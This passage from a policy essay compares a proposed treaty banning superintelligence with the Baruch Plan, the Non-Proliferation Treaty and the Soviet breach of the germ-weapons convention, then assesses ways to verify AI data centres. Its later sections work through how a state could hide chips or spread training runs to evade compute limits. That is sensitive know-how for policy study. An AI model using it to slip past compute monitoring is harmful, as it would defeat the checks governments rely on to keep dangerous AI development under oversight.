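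The difference helps much less if the argument fails to persuade. A government that continues to build after hearing the warnings presumably believes that it can keep control or that the danger is exaggerated. It will see an attack on its data centres as an ordinary attempt to keep it weak, much as China would have seen an American raid in 1964.

The danger from AI would also be harder to live with. Washington could accept a Chinese bomb because it could deter Mao from using it. Robert Johnson's whole case for restraint depended on deterrence, since American forces could destroy China and Chinese leaders knew it. Nobody knows how to deter a superintelligence that has escaped human control, and threatening the government that built it would be useless. A leader who accepted that reasoning would have a much stronger motive to attack even a great power than Kennedy or President Johnson had to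 attack China.

Delay might also be more useful with AI than it would have been in 1964. Setting China back four or five years would not have changed what its bomb could do, so the United States would mainly have postponed the same problem. AI researchers could use those years to learn how to control more capable systems. But a government whose data centres had just been bombed would probably hurry to finish its next project in secret, as Saddam tried to do after Osirak. It would also be much less willing to share safety research with the country that bombed it.

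## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have also tried to control nuclear weapons by agreement. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed giving them up altogether but failed to agree. In 1968, during the Cold War, they signed a treaty to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it has mostly worked. A ban on superintelligence would need both kinds of agreement, because the leading powers would have to restrain themselves as well as other countries.

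### What the United States offered in 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up a commission of 12 countries to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. In March a group of American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished a plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by anyone else would then be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. Similar reasoning underlies the draft AI treaty's presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits is trying to build superintelligence.

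President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the proposed international authority its atomic know-how, but only once the control system was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violations. One of the authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium.

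Baruch also insisted that no great power be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Survey uranium and set up international control | Ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months |
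| Later steps | The United States gives up its bombs | UN committees exchange information and check compliance |
| Punishment | Penalties agreed in advance, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| If the deal collapses halfway | The United States has its bombs and knows where Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs, and a secret Soviet programme may continue |

At the end of December, ten of the commission's members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote could not put the plan into effect because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

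Much of the argument was about the veto, and Time reported in 1946 that delegates were privately calling Baruch's clause on it "unrealistic". The veto was fairly unimportant, though, as Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that September. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission, and if they were unwilling to fight, changing the voting rules would not help. The veto in the AI draft matters more, because it also covers inspections.

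### Who has to go first

Wallace had a better objection to the order of the steps. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining power was American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have quit partway having given up very little. The Soviet Union could not have taken its information back, and the United States could have used the locations of its mines and plants to choose bombing targets.

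The Baruch Plan's sequence created a commitment problem. Suppose that completing the deal was worth 10 to the United States, but stopping after the survey, with its bombs intact and the Soviet programme exposed, was worth 12. An American president could make the offer sincerely in June and still prefer to stop a year later. Soviet leaders who foresaw this would refuse to start. Gromyko's proposed sequence created the same problem for the United States, because the Soviet Union would have been tempted to finish its own bomb once the Americans had destroyed theirs.

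Rivals who don't want to make concessions first can sometimes alternate small steps, so that neither gives up much before the other does. An earlier American plan, by the government scientist Vannevar Bush, would have started by sharing basic science and introduced inspections gradually. But some concessions are hard to divide into small steps. A uranium survey reveals secret information all at once. The United States still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so keeping even a few would have meant keeping much of its advantage. American scientists would also still have known how to build a bomb after the country dismantled its last one.

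As a partial answer, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that the authority spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would have all of them if the agreement collapsed. Baruch kept this proposal. It would have reduced the advantage of breaking the agreement, but it would also have put plants that could make bomb material in more places.

The Soviet Union also had reason to distrust the UN commission. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the commission would decide when each stage of the plan was complete. Most of its members sided with Washington, so Moscow could expect them to delay the final stage, American disarmament, for as long as Washington wanted.

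### Could any plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. The hardest obstacle to remove was that Stalin would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his state's survival. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, because American troops were leaving Europe while the Soviet army stayed, and because they hoped a monopoly would help them in other negotiations.

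American officials also expected their monopoly on the bomb to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to build one soon. A joke in Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Stalin was probably no more willing to disarm. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he followed the UN talks closely, and in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. But a scientific adviser had just warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so the proposal may have been mostly for show. Forty years later, Gromyko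 was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

Bad luck and vanity made agreement even less likely. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the experts' plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. He then told the public so often that his position on the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, but they doubt that better negotiators would have been enough. The Soviet evidence supports their doubt. A fairer order of steps would have removed Moscow's best argument, but it would not have given Stalin a reason to stop a programme he wanted anyway.

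The episode is more encouraging about how quickly a radical idea can become policy. Within ten months of Hiroshima, the only country with the bomb had officially offered to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was possible because the weapon was so frightening and a terrible war had made ordinary politics look inadequate. Supporters of an AI ban who expect a crisis to change minds can fairly cite 1946. But much of the official support was shallow, and by the middle of that year the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. By 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 warheads.

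### How the rivals reached agreement in 1968

By the mid-1960s Britain, France and China also had the bomb, and Moscow was most afraid that West Germany would be next. The United States was planning a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, and Soviet leaders saw this as a step towards a West German bomb. Kennedy had considered giving up the fleet in 1963 in return for Soviet help against China.

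CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how American and Soviet negotiators settled their dispute over nuclear weapons in NATO between 1964 and 1966, while their governments backed opposite sides in Vietnam. President Johnson dropped the proposed NATO nuclear fleet to get a treaty. The Soviet Union tolerated the American bombs already stationed in West Germany and other NATO countries, as long as Americans controlled them.

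Alberque (2017) finds that the American and Soviet governments drafted the treaty's central articles together so that NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements would remain legal. They still took years to agree on the wording. American law already forbade giving nuclear weapons to another country, but the treaty forbids giving them "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes alliances (PIR Center, *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT*, 2025). The treaty doesn't mention American bombs on allied soil, and Russia now claims that NATO's arrangements break it.

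The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five countries keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of its civilian nuclear sites. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Many countries could safely sign because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out, one superpower already protected them from the other.

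Each superpower then pressured its own side. Washington pushed West Germany to join, and in the 1970s it made South Korea and Taiwan drop weapons projects by threatening to withdraw support they depended on. Moscow pressed its allies in Eastern Europe to join, and in 1985 it got North Korea to join by making this a condition of selling it reactors. The two governments also cooperated directly. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Moscow told Washington, Western governments protested to South Africa, and no test took place.

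### Superpower collusion

The NPT is commonly explained either as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for something they wanted, or as a cartel that the nuclear powers forced on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the treaty needed both a bargain and coercion. The superpowers had to coerce a few determined countries, but they could do so only because most countries complied willingly.

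To see why, suppose 30 countries could build a bomb, stopping each one costs 2, and keeping the bomb from spreading is worth 8 to each of the two superpowers. Stopping all 30 would cost 60, far more than the superpowers' combined benefit of 16. If 25 countries comply willingly, stopping the other five costs only 10. That is still more than the benefit to one superpower, but if the two split the cost, each pays 5 for a net gain of 3.

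The superpowers also had to trust each other not to take advantage. If Washington had bullied South Korea while Moscow was arming its own clients, American allies might have doubted Washington's loyalty. A country is also much more willing to go without the bomb if it expects the superpowers to stop its neighbours too. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other countries.

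Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have had a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting selected allies have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China became much less obedient as nuclear powers. France left NATO's military command in 1966. Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it. The data supported their theory, and they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

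The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees about what brought the superpowers together. In his review for Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that the Soviet Union had always worried far more about Germany than about China. The Americans changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach them, which made avoiding war more important than pleasing allies. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was aimed at West Germany. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would bring a danger of world war.

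Nuti's explanation of the timing is probably better, but Coe and Vaynman may still be right about how the treaty worked once it existed. Both accounts are discouraging for an AI ban, because the superpowers learned to cooperate only after 20 years of living with nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, governments will have no chance to build it first and learn from the experience.

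### The record since then

In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are now nine. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), North Korea is the only country to have joined it, violated it and acquired nuclear weapons. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. No country that the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons has tested one while a member, but this somewhat overstates the treaty's success, since North Korea used its years as a member to prepare.

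South Africa went the other way. It secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The superpowers sometimes did not enforce the treaty's aims against countries whose help they wanted. Moscow chose not to criticise India's nuclear test of 1974, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Great powers might likewise tolerate an illegal AI project in a country they found useful.

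Cooperation has weakened further in recent years. Russia and China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea after its early tests, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power rivalry is eroding the whole system. The nuclear powers have also not met their disarmament commitments. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than they had in the 1980s, but neither is close to eliminating them.

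### Why zero is harder than few

Sceptics think this record is weak evidence about whether an AI ban would work, because the great powers did not have to give up anything important under the NPT. They kept their weapons and stopped other countries from getting any. They have not fulfilled the disarmament clause, the only one that would have required a sacrifice from them. This argument is slightly unfair, since the United States did give up its NATO fleet, but the fleet mattered much less than the American arsenal.

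The sceptics add that no company was trying to sell nuclear weapons to the public in 1968, whereas many people now expect to get rich from superintelligence and would lobby against a ban. They also point out that nine nuclear powers may be a decent result, but nine superintelligences would be a disaster if a single one could kill everyone.

Their most interesting argument is that cheating gives a country a bigger advantage under a limit of zero than under a high limit. Suppose two countries agree to keep 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 800 more. Its lead of 1,800 to 1,000 would make little difference. But if they had agreed on zero, the same 800 warheads would give it a nuclear monopoly.

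The difference comes from how many weapons would survive a surprise attack. Assume that each attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying one of the victim's. If both sides have 1,000, the attacker can aim one at each target, and about 500 survive. If the attacker has cheated by building 800 more, it can aim two at 800 of the targets and one at the other 200. About 300 then survive, still plenty to destroy the attacker's cities. Under a limit of zero, the same 800 hidden warheads would face a victim with nothing to retaliate with. A limit of ten would be almost as bad, since the cheat could aim 81 warheads at each of the victim's ten. So rivals who distrust each other may be safer with a fairly high limit than with a very low one.

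An AI ban would prohibit all superintelligence, so anyone who successfully cheated would have the only one. The more fully others complied, the larger the cheater's lead would be.

One reply is that if a country cheated on an AI ban, the others would still have their nuclear weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. But the alleged cheating did not let Russia dominate anyone, because both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. The same would be true of a country that secretly built a superintelligence only if the system couldn't disable other countries' nuclear forces, and nobody knows whether it could.

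Supporters of a ban can also answer that no country would gain from building a superintelligence nobody can control, though that won't deter a government that expects to control it. At least one defender of an AI treaty has conceded that the problem with zero is real.

The financial incentive to cheat is weaker than it looks, because a country that built superintelligence illegally would have to hide it and so couldn't sell it openly. But if the country managed to make a safe system and shared the benefits, nobody might want to punish it any more.

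Sceptics also note that nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident, while AI developers might cross a dangerous line without noticing, and that better hardware will keep making the line easier to reach. Defenders reply that an arbitrary limit is good enough, and that a ban only has to last long enough for safety research to catch up. They add that the world has never tried especially hard to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so the NPT's record doesn't show the best that governments could do.

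The most important reply is that every great power, even one that hopes to cheat, wants its rivals and smaller countries to obey a ban. This is true, and it was nearly enough for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the powers enforcing the treaty had exempted themselves. But a government can want everyone else to obey a rule and still want to break it. Wanting others to obey an AI ban gives Washington and Beijing a reason to watch each other, but not to stop their own programmes.

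### Binding others and binding themselves

An AI ban would resemble the NPT only in the part where the United States and China stop other countries from developing dangerous AI. If the two agreed, they could probably do this more easily than the superpowers did in 1968, because fewer countries are near the frontier and most of them depend on the same few chip suppliers. Both powers would also gain, even if they distrusted each other about everything else.

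But Washington and Beijing could not exempt themselves from the ban as the NPT exempts the five official nuclear powers. A country without nuclear weapons can rely on an ally's for protection, and it can tolerate the five powers' arsenals because those powers deter one another. No ally could protect it from a superintelligence that had escaped control. If Washington and Beijing forbade others to build one while continuing to race, they would do little to reduce the danger, and Japan or India would have much less reason to comply willingly. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the two powers would then have to coerce more countries, and might decide that was not worth the effort.

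The United States and China would therefore have to bind themselves as well, and that part of the ban resembles the Baruch Plan. If China had to open its data centres before American companies stopped training, Chinese leaders could repeat Wallace's complaint about the two cards. If American companies had to stop first, the United States would have Truman's reason to refuse. The draft AI treaty largely avoids this problem by making both countries declare their chips within the same 120 days. Even so, the United States would keep most of the world's AI chips and could pull ahead again if the treaty collapsed. Moving some large data centres to third countries, which the drafters mention but do not include, would reduce that advantage, much as spreading out the atomic plants would have done in 1946.

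The United States has a smaller lead in AI than it had in nuclear weapons in 1946. Groves and others resisted international control partly because they expected to go years without a serious competitor. No American official can expect that now, with China about seven months behind. The shorter lead makes a deal easier if Washington thinks it is too short to be worth protecting, but if Washington thinks seven months could decide who controls superintelligence, it will have as much reason to hold out as it had in 1946.

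## The Soviet breach of the germ-weapons ban, and checking data centres today

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids every member, without exception, to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. It resembles a ban on superintelligence more closely than the NPT does, because the five official nuclear powers exempted themselves from the NPT. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's main negotiators, and it broke the convention from the day it took effect in 1975.

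### A ban without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain, which had already ended its own germ-weapons programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. That November the United States announced that it was giving up its germ weapons, and it soon destroyed them. British officials doubted that anyone could reliably check compliance with such a treaty. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and because germs multiply, inspectors can't track quantities of them as they do with uranium. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency later called peaceful and military research on disease "virtually indistinguishable".

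The British draft still provided for some inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed them from the final text, along with a ban on research. The two countries also changed who would investigate an alleged attack. Britain had wanted the UN Secretary-General to do it, but the final treaty sends complaints to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally (UNIDIR, *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime*, 2019). As of 2019, no government had asked the Council to investigate.

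Members can also call a meeting to discuss their suspicions. Cuba did so in 1997, after accusing the United States of spreading the insects that had ravaged its potato crop. Most delegations were satisfied with how the meeting went, but it reached no verdict.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their germ-weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of germs within a year if a major war seemed likely. Soviet scientists tried to genetically engineer bacteria to resist antibiotics and vaccines.

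Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, tries to explain the decision, though the documents are still secret. Soviet biology was backward, and leading biologists saw military money as a way to catch up. Moscow also seems to have distrusted the American announcement. Soviet officials toured a former American weapons site in 1972, but their delegation's head complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still making germ weapons.

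American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg calls this incredibly foolish but doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision. He is probably right, since Soviet spies never found any sign of such a programme. But without inspections, American officials had no good way to prove to a suspicious Soviet general that they had stopped.

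### Thirteen years to prove one accident

In April 1979, maintenance workers at a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter. Anthrax spores escaped and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to show how long outsiders took to establish what had happened.

Rumours reached a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany that autumn. American analysts went back to their satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. The CIA soon called the evidence circumstantial but compelling. In March 1980 Washington confronted Moscow, which blamed infected meat and refused to let foreign investigators visit.

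The Soviet lie about tainted meat was believable because anthrax was common in the region's animals. Even a leak would not have proved a breach, since the treaty allows research on defences against germ weapons. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, and he was not convinced. The Reagan administration had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and investigators could not substantiate that charge. Meselson pointed out that outsiders could hardly judge the Sverdlovsk case while Washington kept most of the evidence secret. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation plausible.

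Meselson finally got into Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Tissue samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. His team mapped where the victims had been at the time of the leak and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. He then accepted that the CIA had been right about the leak.

Proof of the wider programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described his work. In March 1990 the American and British governments privately asked Moscow to close the programme. Over the following 16 months their leaders and officials raised it as many as 15 times with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed.

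His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Money worked better than pressure, as the United States and the European Union got their experts into many of the civilian sites by paying to convert them to peaceful work.

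### What the breach cost Moscow

The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for breaking the treaty. For the first 14 years, most of the programme's life, nobody could prove the breach, so nobody punished it. Proof alone did not lead to punishment either. Once the United States and Britain had a first-hand witness, they still protested only in private, probably because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while they needed his help on German reunification and nuclear arms.

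If an AI ban worked as badly as the germ-weapons ban did, a defector who came forward after 14 years would be too late to stop a secret project that needed only two or three years to succeed.

An AI ban might have one advantage over the germ-weapons ban, because a threat to resume the banned work would be easier to believe. The United States could have punished Moscow by restarting its own germ-weapons programme, but it had dropped that programme partly because it thought the weapons had little military value, so a threat to restart it would have been hard to believe. By contrast, Washington and Beijing both badly want advanced AI.

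### Inspectors who see too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that most arms control fails over inspections, the obvious remedy for cheating. Inspectors who see enough to catch it may also see enough to help their own side win an arms race or a war.

In their model, one state could build a weapon and the other wants to monitor it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

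- Monitoring must be good enough that the first state would rather comply than cheat.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal can work.

Suppose a state would gain 60 by cheating successfully but would lose the deal, worth 40, if caught. If inspectors catch cheats with probability *d*, the state expects to gain from cheating when 60(1 − *d*) is greater than 40*d*, so inspectors must catch more than 60% of cheats to deter cheating.

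Now suppose the deal is worth 30 to the inspecting state. Without inspections, it would gain only 10 by breaking the deal and attacking, but inspections reveal useful information, which adds 4 to that gain for every ten percentage points of detection. At a detection rate of 60%, attacking is worth 34, so it would attack. It can be trusted only if the rate is below 50%, but the deal needs a rate above 60%, so no rate works. If the inspections revealed half as much, attacking would be worth only 22 at a detection rate of 60%, and the deal could work.

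Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to detect violations without inspectors. In the 1920s the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain feared they would discover how small its stocks of war material were.

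Iraq shows how dangerous the problem can be. In the 1990s, one office both hid Iraq's weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him and had spies among the UN inspectors. Saddam obstructed visits to his palaces partly to stay alive. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which helped bring about the 2003 war.

Better-designed inspections can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

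Coe and Vaynman may blame this problem too much, because governments that simply want more weapons can use secrecy as an excuse. The germ-weapons treaty also looks like an exception, since governments signed it even though nobody could check compliance. But the United States had already decided to give up the weapons, so it risked little by signing. Neither the United States nor China has decided to give up advanced AI.

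### What a data centre would give away

Rivals already know where most large AI data centres are. The greater secrets are inside them, especially the models' weights. If a Chinese inspector copied the weights of the best American model, China could close its seven-month lag immediately. An inspector might also learn how to sabotage a data centre's cooling system.

Intelligence agencies have large data centres of their own. The US National Security Agency would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into its centre in Utah, and China's security services would probably be no more willing to admit American ones. But if a treaty exempted these sites, they would be the obvious places to train an illegal model.

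An AI treaty therefore needs something like the missile sensor, which reveals a violation and very little else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) looks for such methods. Scher later helped draft the treaty to halt superintelligence, so he has reason to hope they work, but the report clearly describes their weaknesses.

### Finding the chips

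Satellites can find big sites, as Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger centre shows, and the power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. This works much less well for smaller sites. A centre with 5,000 H100s might draw about 7 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory. Yet if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the centre would exceed the draft treaty's top limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

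Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than look for buildings. Governments would require owners to register their chips, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the few factories that make them.

Chips could report their own location instead. Trusted servers would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering. Nvidia announced optional location software in late 2025, but a government that wants to hide its chips won't install it.

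### Checking what the chips do

A registered chip might be used to answer customers' questions or to train an illegal model. One way to tell is for the operator to record what every chip does each hour, and for inspectors to check that the unaccounted-for chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

The draft treaty's low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP makes this hard. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaching the limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out a training run of that size. A cheat could also spread the training over a year and use only 0.3% of the centre's chip-hours.

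Inspectors could check the accounts by repeating a random sample of jobs. Suppose that 4% of the recorded jobs are false, that all jobs are the same size, and that repeating a false one always exposes it. Repeating 100 jobs would then catch the cheat 98% of the time. If only 0.3% were false, the same sample would catch the cheat about a quarter of the time, and inspectors would need to repeat around 1,000 jobs to have a high chance of catching it. They would also need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

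A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering questions in text need to exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But this method suits a higher limit than the one in the draft treaty, because one group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about three months.

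The closest equivalent to the missile sensor would be a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could compare the chip's memory with the job the operator had declared and report only whether they matched. It could also destroy the chip if someone opened the case. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. No government is known to require such a device.

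### Asking people

Insiders can reveal projects that satellites and chip registers miss, as Pasechnik did. Inspectors could interview researchers, and governments could promise whistleblowers money and protection. But the Soviet programme employed a great many people for years before one of its senior scientists defected. Few of them knew the whole plan, and the KGB had given them a patriotic reason to keep quiet.

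The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Available in late 2026? | What it could miss | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and power use | Yes | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Little that rivals can't already find out |
| Chip registers and supply-chain checks | Partly, through export controls | Smuggled chips and older chips that nobody declares | How much computing power a country has |
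| Inspectors in data centres | Technically yes, but the two powers have not agreed to it | Undeclared sites | Layout, security and possibly models |
| Location signals from chips | Only in early, optional forms | Older chips and faked signals | Rough location |
| Secure processors on chips | Not in general use | Chips without one, or with a broken one | Very little, if they work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whistleblowers yes, agreed interviews no | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Anything the staff know |

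The verification methods that governments could use soonest would either miss many violations or expose a lot of sensitive information. Scher and Thiergart think checks are feasible even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. That may be technically true, but Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that governments are most likely to refuse this kind of access. Governments that want a treaty later should therefore fund secure processors now.

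### Could a state train a model in secret?

The most obvious objection is that a cheat could hide its chips, or scatter them among many small sites and train one model across all of them. Training across sites is slower, but engineers are getting better at it. Scher and Thiergart think a state under a ban would probably cheat this way, and warn that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

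They reply that hidden chips still have to come from somewhere. That is a good answer for new chips, since so few factories can make them, but a weaker one for the millions already sold. Scher and colleagues would search for those by combining sales records, electricity data, spying, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. These methods would surely miss some chips, especially where the government itself was hiding them.

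How much this matters depends on how many chips are missing. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 1% of them. Those 10,000 chips could pass the treaty's top limit in 28 hours, but would need about 19 months to match Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. A run ten times larger than Grok 4's would take 16 years. So inspectors who found 99% of the chips could not enforce the limit exactly, but they could probably stop a secret project from using far more computing power than today's frontier models. If the country hid 10% of its chips, each run would take a tenth as long.

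### How fast would a fixed limit loosen?

The other strong objection is that, as algorithms improve, a fixed limit will permit more capable models every year.

Grok 4 used roughly 500 times as much computation in 2025 as the draft treaty would allow. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. The number of years until developers could train an equally capable model within the limit is

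log 500 / log 3 ≈ 5.7,

which means early 2031. If the treaty's restrictions on research halved the pace, so that the factor was about 1.7 a year, the date would be late 2036. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, it would be 2028.

Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need. If it would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms, the limit would prevent it for about eight years at the current pace of algorithmic progress, and for nearly 17 at half that pace. That could be enough time to learn how to control such systems, but it could also fall far short.

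The draft treaty lets governments lower the limit as algorithms improve, but each reduction makes cheating harder to detect. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the top limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to keep up. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in three days, and the treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in ordinary university departments.

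The alternative is to slow progress in algorithms. Limits on chips would help, because researchers need large experiments to test many of their ideas. The draft treaty would also ban some of the research directly. The research ban is the part of an AI ban that most resembles the germ-weapons treaty, whose negotiators dropped a proposed ban on research. A few people testing a better training method may look just like a few people improving a medical chatbot.

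Inspectors would then depend mainly on what researchers were willing to tell them. Researchers could speak more easily in the United States, where employees of AI companies already criticise their employers in public, than in China, where the state controls the press. American officials would therefore have more reason to fear secret research in China than Chinese officials would have to fear it in the United States. During the Cold War, a similar imbalance led the United States to demand inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them.

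## American and Chinese talks on AI up to late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, but they mostly agreed to keep talking. Their governments have not yet begun to negotiate over inspectors.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China reached their first agreement on AI in Lima in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little change from Washington, because American nuclear policy had included much the same commitment since 2022. Although neither side could check whether the other kept the promise, the two rivals had agreed on one thing that AI must not do.

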